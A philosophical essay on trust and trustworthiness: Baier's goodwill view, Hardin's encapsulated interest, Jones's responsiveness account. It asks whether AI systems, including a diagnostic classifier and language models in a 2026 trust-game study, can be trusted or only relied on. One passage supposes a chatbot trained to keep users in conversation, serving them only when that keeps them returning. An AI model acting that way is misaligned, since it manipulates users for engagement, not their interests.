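# Trust and trustworthiness: can an AI system be owed trust?

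## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that one party takes towards another on whom it depends. Trustworthiness is the quality in a person, an organisation or perhaps a machine that makes trust in it well placed. Moral philosophers wrote little about either until 1986, when Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust*, complained of "a strange silence on the topic" in moral philosophy. A large literature has appeared since, most of it about trust between people. Engineers and regulators now also speak of "trustworthy AI", and the European Commission set out principles for it in 2019. Philosophers dispute whether people can trust an AI system in the sense in which they trust one another, or can only rely on it, and whether the phrase is apt depends on the answer.

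A patient has a fever and a mole that has changed shape. She takes her temperature with a thermometer. At the clinic, a diagnostic AI classifies a photograph of the mole as harmless or suspicious, and a doctor examines her, reads both results and decides what to do. The patient depends on all three, and an error from any of them could leave her worse off. In everyday speech, she might say she trusts all three. Most philosophers who write on trust would accept the word for the doctor, treat it as a figure of speech for the thermometer, and disagree about the AI.

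### An attitude and a property

Trust and trustworthiness often go together, but either can occur without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification and was convicted of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her. Learning that she was unqualified would have changed their attitude towards her without changing anything about her.

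The opposite case is an honest witness whom nobody believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* uses an example that the philosopher Miranda Fricker took from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man falsely charged with raping a white woman, knows what happened and testifies truthfully, but the jurors dismiss his testimony because of their racial prejudice.

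Patients may also trust the diagnostic AI more or less than it deserves. Durán and Pozzi observe that a system that identifies cancerous moles with about 95 per cent accuracy is more reliable than one with about 35 per cent accuracy, whatever patients feel about either. A survey could show that patients have grown more confident in such systems without showing whether the systems deserve that confidence.

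### Relying on something

Trust usually has a limited object. The political theorist Russell Hardin, among others, uses the standard three-part form, "A trusts B to do X". A patient trusts her doctor to judge a mole, without having any view on the doctor's unrelated skills. Baier prefers "A trusts B with valued thing C", because it shows how much discretion the trustee (the party trusted) generally has. The patient entrusts some of the care of her health to the doctor, who decides what that care requires. This discretion has limits. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and repaints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive, by taking charge of more than the parents entrusted.

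A minority of philosophers think the three-part form is not the basic one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Faulkner's argument that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. It also reports a parallel argument from love, which nobody analyses as loving someone *for* some particular thing. These are good reasons to doubt that all trust fits the form, but trust in doctors and diagnostic tools mostly does, because the task is the reason we depend on them.

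On nearly every account, trust involves reliance. Most philosophers use Richard Holton's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust*: to rely on something happening is to plan on it happening, to "work around the supposition" that it will. A person can do this without fully believing that it will happen. A patient who goes to work because her thermometer reads normal has relied on it, even if she half suspects that the battery is low. She relies on an AI system in the same way if she skips a biopsy because it classified her mole as harmless.

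Reliance so defined can rest on convenience or necessity. If only one doctor is on call, the patient has an excellent reason to rely on that doctor, even with no reason to think well of him. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues that because reliance responds to practical reasons of this kind and trust does not, it is puzzling how trust could involve reliance. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* helps by distinguishing trusting behaviour from an attitude of trust. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab a partner's hand, and in doing so trust the partner to keep hold, while still distrusting the partner's grip. Similarly, a hospital could secure trusting behaviour by instructing its staff to follow an AI system's output, but the instruction cannot by itself produce an attitude of trust.

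The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for the attitude of trust. The trustor (the party that trusts) must accept being vulnerable, rely on the trustee to be competent, and rely on the trustee to be willing.

Checking on someone removes the vulnerability that trust requires. A parent who lends a teenager the car and then secretly follows it the whole way is no longer trusting the teenager. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that buying extra insurance is different, because insurance reduces the damage if things go wrong but does not stop the teenager from misbehaving. On this view, a clinic that has a specialist re-read every photograph the AI classifies has put very little trust in the AI, though that may well be the right policy.

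Competence applies to all three things the patient depends on. A thermometer can be accurate or inaccurate, and so can a classifier. Willingness is harder to apply to either. The doctor may be able to spot a melanoma but not bother to look. A thermometer has no such gap between ability and willingness, and much of the disagreement among philosophers is about whether an AI system has anything like this gap.

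### Betrayal and disappointment

If trust includes reliance, something else must distinguish it from reliance alone. Most later writers use Baier's test, which is that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours told the time by them. If he had overslept one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them.

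The test gives clear answers for the thermometer and the doctor. If the thermometer fails, the patient may be annoyed or even angry. Wright (2010), in *Trust and trustworthiness*, says the same of a refrigerator that breaks down and ruins the milk. Neither appliance has betrayed anyone. If the doctor skipped the examination to leave early, the patient has every right to feel let down and demand an explanation. The answer is less clear for the AI. If it misses a melanoma, she may feel wronged, but it is not obvious that the system itself wronged her.

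Later writers often reduce Baier's test to betrayal alone, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that this is a mistake. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post feels let down when the defender fails to, but it would be absurd to call this betrayal. An author who misses a journal's deadline lets the editor down, but one who sends the promised paper to a rival journal arguably betrays the editor, because the arrangement called for loyalty. The correction matters for medicine, where most failures of trust involve carelessness rather than treachery. It also makes the test easier for a machine to pass, since letting someone down requires less than betraying them, though a broken thermometer still cannot do even that.

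A further exception is what philosophers call therapeutic trust. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they expect to misuse it, hoping that this will make the teenager more responsible in time. If the teenager does misuse it, the parents have little reason to be surprised. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats therapeutic trust as unusual and sets it aside.

Laboratory work suggests that people are averse to the risk of betrayal itself, beyond the risk of losing money. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who can return some of it or keep it. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, varied whether the second player was a person or a machine that reproduced human choices with the same probabilities. Participants trusted the humans less, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to ambiguity and beliefs about how others would behave.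 *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* reports an experiment that held the probability of betrayal fixed and varied whether investors could learn that it had happened. Investors who could learn of a betrayal invested about a third less.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study of five games in which participants cooperated less once they knew that ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions. They expected it to be selfish and played defensively. The findings are compatible, because the machine in the trust game copied human behaviour, while the people playing against ChatGPT were guessing how a chatbot would behave and guessed badly. But none of this settles Baier's question, which is about which reaction is fitting. People can have reactions that aren't fitting, such as anger at a car.

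A common explanation of why the reaction is fitting distinguishes two senses of "expect". A predictive expectation is a belief about what will happen, while a normative expectation is a view about what someone ought to do, and includes holding them responsible for doing it. Kant's neighbours had only the predictive kind. The patient has both, because she thinks her doctor will examine the mole properly and also that the doctor owes it to her. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker uses this distinction to separate trust from reliance. Faulkner uses a related contrast to separate two kinds of trust, predictive trust, which can only be disappointed, and "affective" trust, which can be betrayed.

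Normative expectations can be unreasonable, and failing to meet an unreasonable one is not evidence that a trustee is untrustworthy. Hawley (2015) argues in *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor* that healthy trust in medicine depends on understanding which expectations are reasonable. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a patient who expects antibiotics for a common cold. A doctor can refuse without being untrustworthy, and would not demonstrate trustworthiness by giving in for fear of losing the patient's trust.

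The word "should" is ambiguous when applied to the AI. "It should have caught that" may mean only that systems with its record usually catch such things, as in "the bus should be here by now". It may also be a complaint, which needs someone to answer it, and the sentence does not specify whether that is the system, the clinic or the developer.

### Distrust

A patient who does not trust an AI system does not necessarily distrust it. D'Cruz (2020), in *Trust and Distrust*, calls the two attitudes contraries, not contradictories: nobody can hold both towards the same person on the same matter, but a person can hold neither. For example, he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because he has no evidence either way. Faulkner disagrees, arguing that people who lose a trust they had taken for granted are left with distrust. D'Cruz replies that this describes how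 trust ends and does not cover cases where it never began. Even lost trust can give way to agnosticism, for instance when someone's good record turns out to reflect only a lack of other options.

Distrust is also more than a lack of reliance. Katherine Hawley, whose work D'Cruz discusses, does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be insulting to say that she distrusts them to do it. A page from the University of St Andrews, where she taught, says that nobody distrusts a table for failing to tell the time. Distrust implies criticism, so someone who wrongly distrusts a friend owes them an apology, while someone who merely chooses not to rely on a friend does not.

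Distrust can be a vague criticism. A patient may distrust a doctor who seems inattentive, or too interested in drug companies' money, without expecting any particular lapse. Distrust also spreads from one matter to others, depending on what prompts it. If a homeowner doubts someone's skill at wiring, the distrust may be limited to wiring, but if they doubt that the person cares what happens to them, it will extend to most of their dealings.

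Suppose the patient asks for a human opinion because nobody has tested the AI on skin like hers. She has only declined to rely on it. Calling this distrust would imply that the AI had failed in a way it could be criticised for, and whether an AI can be criticised in that way is part of what is in dispute.

### Possible, justified and well placed

Arguments about whether to trust something often conflate three questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. Trust is *possible* (the encyclopedia's word is "plausible") only where the conditions for it exist, which they do not between people who feel nothing but antagonism. It is *justified* when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence. It is *well placed*, or well grounded, when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. Alemi's patients may have had justified trust, since it is reasonable to believe a psychiatrist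 with an apparently genuine post, but their trust was badly placed. Someone who picks a doctor by the colour of the front door and happens to find an excellent one has trust that is well placed but not justified.

Accuracy figures help to justify relying on the diagnostic AI, but they don't settle the prior question of whether it can be trusted at all. Durán and Pozzi try to show this gap with an image classifier that reportedly identified criminals from their facial features with about 95 per cent accuracy. They argue that even if the classifier were reliable, its outputs would not merit trust, since a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate due process. Much of the wrong lies in what the judge does with the output, which weakens the example. It still shows that a system can be highly accurate while every moral question about using it remains open.

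Being worthy of trust is also different from having a claim to be trusted. In *Is there a moral duty for doctors to trust patients?*, Rogers argues that doctors' trust in patients is morally important. The argument concerns the trust doctors should give as well as what patients are like.

### The extra factor

Hawley described trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", and philosophers have proposed many candidates for that factor. Some philosophers think trust doesn't need one. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, trusting something means judging that the risk of relying on it is low. We can then trust a thermometer in the same sense that we trust a doctor.

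Motives-based accounts require the trustee to act from the right kind of motive. Hardin thinks this motive is self-interest, since trustworthy people want to keep a relationship going and so count the trustor's interests among their own. Baier thinks it is goodwill. Others require moral integrity or a settled virtue of character.

Other accounts leave the trustee's motive largely open. Holton holds that the trustor treats the trustee as a person responsible for their actions and is ready to feel betrayed. Walker explains trust in terms of normative expectations. Jones in her later work, like Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, holds that the trustee must respond to the fact that someone is counting on them. Hawley requires the trustee to have a commitment and meet it, for whatever reason. A few philosophers no longer look for a single factor and hold that there are several kinds of trust.

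In 1996, when she still favoured a goodwill account of trust, Jones wrote that machinery can be relied on but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". The thermometer is machinery and the doctor is an agent. Whether the diagnostic AI can be trusted or only relied on depends on what it takes to be an agent, and on what else an agent needs in order to be trusted.

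## Hardin's account: trustworthiness as self-interest

Hardin's candidate for the extra factor requires less of the trustee's character than the others do. The trustee needs a large enough stake in the relationship, but doesn't need goodwill or principles. A machine without a conscience might therefore qualify, provided it has something to gain.

### Encapsulated interest

Hardin set out the view in his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*. On this view, I trust you when I think you want our relationship to continue and therefore have your own reason to take my interests seriously. A family doctor who hopes to keep a patient for twenty years has this kind of reason to examine the patient's mole carefully. The definition on the book's first page, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, ends with "you encapsulate my interests in your own".

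Hardin requires the trustee to take my interests into account because they are mine. The trustee usually does so because the relationship with me is worth keeping. Two people's interests can coincide without either encapsulating the other's in this way. An airline pilot, for example, wants the plane to land safely because she is on it, and would want this whoever the passengers were.

Hardin can hold this view without thinking that everyone is selfish. Cook explains in *Trust in Society*, a volume to which Hardin contributed, that a trustee can also encapsulate someone's interests by identifying so closely with that person that their welfare becomes part of the trustee's own. The account therefore covers mothers and children as well as business partners, but it leaves out acts done purely because they are right.

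In *Internet Capital* (Hardin 2004), an essay on cooperation online, Hardin writes that trusting someone means believing they have a strong interest in not letting you down, not that they never will. He adds that nobody can maintain relationships of this kind with vast numbers of people, so trust can govern only a small part of social life.

### Why trustworthiness comes first

For Hardin, to trust someone is just to believe that they are trustworthy. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, quotes him as saying that "I believe you are trustworthy" and "I trust you" are equivalent. Trust then depends on the evidence, as other beliefs do. A patient cannot decide to trust her doctor any more than she can decide to believe that it is raining. She earns no moral credit for trusting the doctor, and any credit due belongs to the doctor.

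Hardin complains that many supposed theories of trust are really theories of trustworthiness. As Cook summarises his argument, much public worry about declining trust is better understood as worry about a lack of trustworthiness, and if everybody were trustworthy there would be no problem of trust.

The same reasoning applies to general trust, meaning trust in people at large. For decades, pollsters in many countries have asked whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. In the results Simpson surveys, people who give the trusting answer report better health and live longer, and countries with many such people have faster growth and less corruption. Hardin thinks that general trust is good only where people are trustworthy, and that among swindlers it leads to more people being cheated. Honest neighbours could explain both the trusting answers and the good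 outcomes. One study in Simpson's survey found that trusting people do better economically but that too much trust lowers income, as Hardin would expect. The correlations still leave open whether people should trust more, because trust sometimes makes people more trustworthy, as parents hope when they lend a teenager the car.

### A repeated trust game

A repeated version of the trust game makes Hardin's condition exact. In each round the trustor sends 10 dollars, which the experimenter triples to 30. The trustee can return 15 and keep 15, which leaves the trustor 5 dollars ahead, or keep all 30, after which the trustor ends the relationship. After each round in which the trustee returns 15, the two play another with probability *p*.

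A trustee who always honours the trust expects 15 dollars now, 15*p* from the next round, 15*p*² from the one after that, and so on:

15 + 15*p* + 15*p*² + … = 15 / (1 − *p*)

Keeping everything yields 30 dollars once. Honouring the trust is worth 15 / (1 − *p*) dollars, which is more than 30 when *p* is above one half and equal to 30 when *p* is exactly one half. If the chance of another round is 0.9, honouring the trust is worth 150 dollars. If it is 0.2, honouring the trust is worth only 18.75. Waiting one round before cheating does not change the threshold, since it yields 15 + 30*p*, which also reaches 30 when *p* is one half.

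The threshold rises with the trustee's generosity. A trustee who returns a fraction *r* of the 30 dollars keeps 30(1 − *r*) each round, and by the same calculation this pays when *p* is at least *r*. The chance of another round must therefore be at least one in three for the trustee to return a third, which only gives the trustor her 10 dollars back, and at least two in three for the trustee to return two thirds. Self-interest can support generous treatment, but only in relationships that are likely to last.

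Even in a long relationship, cheating can be more profitable if the stakes in one round are high enough. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 but that in one round the trustor sends 100 dollars instead of 10. The trustee can keep 300, or return half and expect 135 from later ordinary rounds, for a total of 285. Hardin makes the same point by noting that hardly anyone would sell a house to a friend in exchange for twenty years of monthly payments that no court would enforce.

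A known final round weakens the incentive more. The trustee has no reason to return anything in the last of ten rounds, so a trustor who sees this will send nothing. The trustee then has no reason to return anything in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Hardin expects such "endgame effects" to be worse online, where people can vanish at any moment. The incentive also fails if the trustee loses nothing by replacing a cheated trustor, so the trustee has to value the relationship with this particular person.

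### The sexist employer

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn McLeod objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well so that they will stay and he can daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but because they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest and still keep them by serving enough of their other interests. He seems to meet Hardin's standard. McLeod thinks the women would deny that he was trustworthy if they knew his main reason for employing them, and she concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.

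The three-part form of trust gives Hardin a partial answer. The women trust their employer to pay them on time and divide the work fairly, and in those matters his interest encapsulates theirs. Hardin could add that this interest may lapse as soon as the employer tires of someone, so a well-informed employee would not count on it for long. These replies have some force, but a woman who learned the truth would not only revise her estimate of how long the job would last but also think that he had been using her all along.

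Simpson helps explain why with an idea from McGeer and Pettit, who call trust "publicly avowable", meaning that both sides can say openly what their dependence rests on without undermining it. Business partners can tell each other that they stay honest because they want to go on working together. The sexist employer could not tell his staff why he treats them well. His case is therefore a strong objection to accepting every interest in a continuing relationship as a basis for trust, but only a weak objection to accepting ordinary mutual advantage. Hardin could exclude the employer by requiring that the trustee's reason be avowable, but he would then concede that the kind of motive matters as well as its strength.

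The philosopher Lawrence Becker raised the broader worry that trust, as Hardin describes it, is just knowledge and power. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, answers with an example from Hardin. If I hold a gun to your head, I have power over you and know it is in your interest to obey, but nobody would say I trust you, because I am too certain of what you will do. This example shows only that trust involves risk, and relying on a thermometer whose battery may be low also involves risk.

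### Strangers and moral character

In a one-off dealing with a stranger, the chance of another round is close to zero, and the repeated game predicts that the trustee will keep everything. Hardin accepts this and thinks people mostly manage such dealings without trust, by relying on institutions that deter cheating. In the small societies that David Hume described, everyone could watch everyone else. Large societies need governments to enforce contracts, and also use professional certification and commercial reputation.

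Hardin treats reputation as a sign of future interests more than a record of past character. His example is John Wanamaker, whose Philadelphia department store promised a full refund on anything it sold, when most shops left buyers to look after themselves. A shop that has spent years building a good name has a great deal to lose by cheating one customer. Hardin writes of his own dealings with stores that "trust is not an issue" and that "competence is the whole story".

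Hardin's account fits our dealings with shops better than our dealings with other people. Simpson describes asking a passer-by the way to the station, thanking her, and then immediately asking the person beside her the same thing. The passer-by would take this as an insult. She has no continuing relationship with the questioner and no reputation at stake, yet the questioner seems to have offered her trust and then withdrawn it. Hardin could reply that trust was barely at issue because little was at risk, but that would not explain why she is offended. McLeod mentions another explanation of trust in strangers, which is that we presume they have moral integrity and will stand by common decency.

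Simpson had made this point against Hardin ten years earlier, in *Trustworthiness and Moral Character* (2013). He argues that self-interested responses to outside rewards and penalties cannot explain many socially important forms of trustworthiness, and that moral character plausibly explains some of them. For example, a doctor covering a single night shift may see a patient from another city whom they will never meet again. If the doctor skimps on the examination, the consequences may not appear for years. Many doctors would still examine the patient properly.

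Hardin can point to the medical licence and to the hospital that could dismiss the doctor. Such constraints matter, and they may be what keeps a tired doctor careful. But nobody can inspect every examination. Inspection also depends on inspectors doing their own work honestly when nobody is checking, so adding more inspectors raises the same problem about them.

In *Internet Capital*, Hardin says that accounts of trust based on moral commitment or on character are credible and that each probably applies to some relationships, but he thinks encapsulated interest is far more common. He also suggests that morality and interest often work together. A member of a small community may cooperate both because it seems right and because the neighbours would punish a refusal, and people may come to see as right what they first did for mutual advantage.

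Hardin also argues against explaining trustworthiness by character. You may trust someone whom I distrust, and we may both be correct, because she values her relationship with you and not the one with me. If trustworthiness were a fixed trait, one of us would have to be mistaken. This is an advantage of his account, but it counts only against the simplest theories of character, because a person of principle can owe you something that she does not owe me.

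Laboratory results fit poorly with Hardin's claim about what is common. The classic trust game pairs anonymous strangers for a single round, so a purely self-interested trustee would return nothing. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) takes its human baseline from a meta-analysis in which trustees returned on average 37.2 per cent of what they received. At that rate, a trustor who sends 10 dollars, which is tripled, gets back a little over 11. Hardin could say that the players bring habits from everyday life, where most dealings repeat. If so, trustees keep those habits even when they no longer serve their interest, which is close to what Simpson means by character.

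Anomaly (2017) suggests a way to combine the two views. He argues that trade promotes trustworthiness, and that institutions that reward trustworthy people create the conditions for moral progress. Incentives might then help form a character that remains trustworthy without them. This supports Hardin's practical advice to build good institutions and is compatible with Simpson's explanation of the night doctor.

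Hardin's other option is to widen "interest" so that a doctor who cares about her patients has an interest in their health even on the last night. He already treats love between intimates this way. But widening the term brings his account closer to Baier's appeal to goodwill, because the doctor's conduct is then explained by her care for her patients rather than by self-interest. The narrower sense keeps his account distinctive but can't explain why she acts as she does.

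### Whether an AI system has a stake

On the narrow reading, a trustworthy machine would need interests, a relationship that served them, and a disposition to look after the user for the sake of that relationship. The diagnostic AI that classified the patient's mole fails the first condition, because it has nothing to gain if the clinic keeps using it or to lose if the clinic switches it off. Its developer has a commercial interest in keeping the clinic as a customer, but that is a reason to consider trusting the developer rather than the AI.

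Other systems pursue goals in a looser sense. A few lines of code could return 15 dollars whenever the chance of another round is at least one half and keep all 30 otherwise. The program would play as a self-interested trustee should. If having a goal is enough for having interests, the program encapsulates the interests of anyone who plays with it, which is hard to believe. If having interests requires that things can go well or badly for their owner, the program has none, and its good behaviour reflects only its instructions. Anyone who accepts the program as trustworthy has accepted McLeod's charge that Hardin's account describes reliability rather than trustworthiness.

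Hardin notes that players of online games can interact in an orderly way without trusting one another, because the software limits the moves they can make. A classifier that can only answer "harmless" or "suspicious" is similarly constrained. A language model, which produces text in response to almost any request, can act in far more ways, so a user has more to be unsure about. That uncertainty leaves room for trust in Hardin's sense, but it does not give the model a self-interested reason to be trustworthy.

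Memory across conversations would supply part of what Hardin's account requires. A trustee who cannot recognise a returning trustor cannot treat her differently because of their history. A chatbot that remembers a patient's allergies and her fear of needles can serve her better than one that starts afresh each time. But a filing cabinet can also hold her records. Hardin requires the trustee to value the relationship, and memory alone does not make a system value it.

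A training reward need not give a model an interest in keeping a user's trust, although the word "reward" suggests a benefit. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This shapes the model's behaviour but does not necessarily make the model want a high score, just as a breeder who selects gentle dogs does not thereby make them want to be selected. Even a model that did pursue reward might have no stake in a particular user. Her departure does not change its score if training has ended, and if training continues on user feedback, her satisfaction might count, but only as one rating among many.

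That falls short of Hardin's requirement that the trustee take my interests into account because they are mine. A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly may serve the patient well because she wants roughly what the raters wanted, just as the passengers' interests coincide with the pilot's. A developer could instead reward a chatbot for keeping each user in conversation. That would tie its training to continuing relationships, but it would also put the system in the sexist employer's position, with reason to serve a user's interests only when doing so kept her coming back.

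### Language models in the trust game

Yan and colleagues tried to measure how much language models reciprocate trust. They tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, including versions of GPT-4 and GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. They wanted to find each model's "prior", meaning the share of the money it predicts a trustee will return, given little evidence about the players.

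Each model was prompted to imagine being a behavioural economist studying pairs of players. The prompt gave the results of five earlier pairs, in which the trustors had sent 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars and the experimenter had tripled each amount. The model then predicted what fraction of 100 tokens a new trustee would return. The researchers used the answer to generate five new transactions for the next prompt, and repeated this for 30 rounds. They ran 30 chains from each of nine starting return rates between 10 and 90 per cent, for a total of 270 chains per model. Because each prompt contains so little evidence, the influence of the starting rate fades and the predictions come to reflect the model's own expectation. The chains typically settled within 20 rounds.

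GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130, where zero means the distributions are identical. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted that trustees would return less than the human average of 37.2 per cent. The distributions for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two separate peaks, as if the models were predicting the behaviour of two different kinds of trustee.

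These figures are mostly predictions about someone else. The researchers also had models play the trustee after seeing one earlier transaction, and reported how well the priors predicted GPT-4.1's choices. Predictions from GPT-4.1's own prior were typically off by about 12 percentage points of the return rate, compared with about 13 for the human distribution and 16 for a prior that treated every rate as equally likely. GPT-4.1's expectations therefore help predict how it plays, but only slightly better than human data do.

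In a second experiment, the researchers described the trustor to GPT-4.1 in various ways, from an unnamed doctor to well-known public figures. The average return it predicted ranged from 29.8 to 44.7 per cent. Warmth mattered much more than competence. According to the researchers' fitted model, GPT-4.1 would expect a trustee to return about 18 per cent to a trustor who was neither warm nor competent, 20 per cent to one who was competent but cold, 34 or 35 per cent to one who was warm but incompetent, and about 45 per cent to one who was both warm and competent.

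The model was responding to a description, in line with a familiar human stereotype, though at first this looks like sensitivity to whose interests are at stake. It had no history with any of these trustors and expected none, whereas Hardin's trustee responds to the value of an actual relationship.

On Hardin's account, a trustee's responses in the game do not "directly reveal trustworthiness", as Yan and colleagues claim they do. A person who returns 15 dollars gives up money she could have spent, whereas GPT-4.1 had no use for the tokens and lost nothing by returning them. The results show that some models have learned what human trustees tend to do, and that GPT-4.1 behaves roughly like those trustees when given the role. They give no evidence that a model has interests, or that it counts a user's interests among its own.

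A closer test of Hardin's condition would have a model play the trustee repeatedly while the experimenter varied the chance of another round. If the model returned far less when that chance fell below the threshold, this would suggest that it was tracking the game's incentives. But a model could do that by following the arithmetic in the prompt, so the experimenter would still need to show that losing the relationship would be a loss to the model.

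## Goodwill, responsiveness and commitment

Self-interest does not easily explain why a doctor covering a single night shift would examine a stranger carefully. Hardin's rivals explain it by the doctor's feelings, reasons, responsibility for her actions or commitments.

### Goodwill

For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits, their fear, or any other motive they could have while wishing you ill or not thinking of you at all. She first defines trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or a lack of goodwill, without expecting that they will. On this view, a trustworthy person does what you rely on them to do because they wish you well.

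In one of Annette Baier's examples, someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, and the customers have nowhere else to buy it. Without trusting anyone, they may rely on new security guards to deter other poisoners, and on the shopkeeper to take precautions because poisonings are bad for profits. But they may also trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least where this does not cut into his profits. Hardin, who thought competence was "the whole story" in his dealings with shops, would see no need to trust the shopkeeper in this way.

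Goodwill helps explain why trust can be betrayed. If you relied on someone's habits and those habits changed, you made a bad prediction, but if you relied on someone to care about you and they failed you, you may learn that they did not care. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, quotes Avishai Margalit's view that the real insult in betrayal is discovering that you were not on the betrayer's mind at all.

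In 1996 Jones defined trust as optimism that another person's goodwill and competence will extend to our dealings with her, and added the condition that we expect her to respond "directly and favorably" to the thought that we are counting on her. This thought need not outweigh everything else, but we would not trust someone who always noticed that we were counting on her and always found something more important.

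The added condition explains why trust can be unwelcome. A man is unlikely to mind if his neighbour thinks he is kind, but he may mind very much if she counts on him to feed her cat all summer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who resent being trusted object to being counted on, and a definition that mentioned only goodwill would leave this out.

Jones also compared trust to hope, because both affect how we see people. Othello trusts Iago and so misses signs of danger that anyone else would notice. Cogley, in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*, replies that ordinary beliefs can bias us in the same way, as when we assume a likeable person is competent. He adds that hope is too weak to amount to trust. A woman whose husband has had an affair may decide not to check on him while he travels, because she cannot bear to live that way. She hopes he will be faithful but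 does not believe it. She lets the marriage depend on him without trusting him. Cogley therefore replaces Jones's optimism with belief.

### The confidence trickster

Holton objects to goodwill accounts of trust because a con artist can rely on your goodwill without trusting you. Cogley develops the objection using Bernie Madoff, whose investment business was a fraud. Suppose Madoff tells a kind-hearted investor that he has raised nearly all the money for a wonderful deal and that it will collapse without her. He believes she is generous and able to pay, and that she will give him the money because he is counting on her. He meets Jones's definition of trust, even if belief replaces optimism in it. Yet it would be absurd for him to feel betrayed if she turned him down.

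Cogley repairs the goodwill account by requiring the trustor to believe that the trustee *owes* them goodwill. He argues that feeling betrayed is feeling angry, sad or disgusted because someone has ruptured an important relationship. Friendship, marriage and parenthood are partly made up of norms about how people should treat each other, including one he calls the trust norm, which requires a person to show goodwill to the other party because that party is counting on her. Madoff knows that the investor owes him no goodwill, because he is only pretending to be her friend.

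This deals with the trickster but makes trust outside close relationships harder to explain. Cogley considers a customer whose dry-cleaner returns a new shirt with a tear in it. He says she would be angrily disappointed rather than betrayed, so she may not have trusted the dry-cleaner in the relevant sense. That reply works only if betrayal is the test. Baier's own test also includes being let down, and the customer could reasonably say the dry-cleaner had let her down. Cogley leaves open whether the trust norm applies between doctors and patients.

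Trust in strangers is a problem for goodwill accounts generally. A traveller who asks the way in a foreign city has no idea whether the passer-by likes her. Baier, who uses this example, can reply that very little goodwill is enough. But kindness is sometimes a reason not to do what the trustor is relying on. *Demoralising Trust* uses an example from McLeod's work, in which a patient trusts her doctor to be frank, but the doctor is reluctant to tell her how ill she is for fear of upsetting her.

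Jones eventually gave up the goodwill account because she could not find a suitable meaning for "goodwill". Friendly feeling is too narrow, since we trust many people who have none for us. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article she published in 2012, she argues that if goodwill also covers honesty, benevolence and conscientiousness, it becomes a "meaningless catch all" for any positive motive, including motives unrelated to the trustor. She also considers excluding only motives compatible with ill will, but objects that on a bad morning she might snarl at the whole world and still come through for the people counting on her.

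### Responding to someone who counts on you

In the same draft, Jones asks why we need the words "trust" and "trustworthy" when we already have "rely" and "reliable". People can control a river with embankments, but the river cannot anticipate what they will do. Dogs can anticipate each other's behaviour. Share traders also guess what other traders expect, but each is still pursuing their own business. People can also notice that someone is counting on them to do something and treat this as a reason to do it. Nobody can manage alone, so we all have an interest in encouraging this response, and Jones thinks the concept of trustworthiness serves to identify and promote it.

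On her definition, a person B is trustworthy to A in some area of their dealings if and only if B is competent in that area and would treat A's counting on her there as a compelling reason to act. To count on something is to plan on it in a way that leaves you worse off if it does not happen. A compelling reason is hard to outweigh but does not override everything, so a doctor who misses your appointment because she is resuscitating another patient has not shown herself untrustworthy.

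Goodwill can explain why someone responds to your dependence, but this account doesn't require it. A friend may respond because she is fond of you, and a doctor because she is conscientious. Both treat your counting on them as a reason, which is enough.

Someone who keeps careful track of your wishes because she is afraid of you is responding to the threat and not to your dependence on her. If she learns that she can let you down this once without being punished, she has no reason left to help, even though she is still afraid of you. A friend who is still fond of you goes on treating your dependence as a reason to help, whether or not helping benefits her. Jones rejects self-interest on the same grounds as fear, since someone who serves your interests for the sake of her own will stop when the two conflict.

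This account explains trust between strangers well. A passer-by can respond to a lost traveller without liking her, sharing her values or expecting to see her again. Jones is therefore more hopeful about life in large, anonymous cities than people who think trustworthiness depends on close communities.

McGeer and Pettit hold a similar view and, as Kelsall explains it, treat trustworthiness as a capacity. It is more *dependable* if the trustee responds in a wider range of situations, and more *durable* if the response survives pressures such as fear or a bribe. Kelsall compares trustworthiness to the strength of a man who can lift heavy weights almost anywhere but runs away whenever he sees a mouse. Similarly, a doctor might respond to every patient's needs until a manager told her to see twice as many. A patient choosing a doctor would want to know about both qualities.

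### Signalling what others can count on

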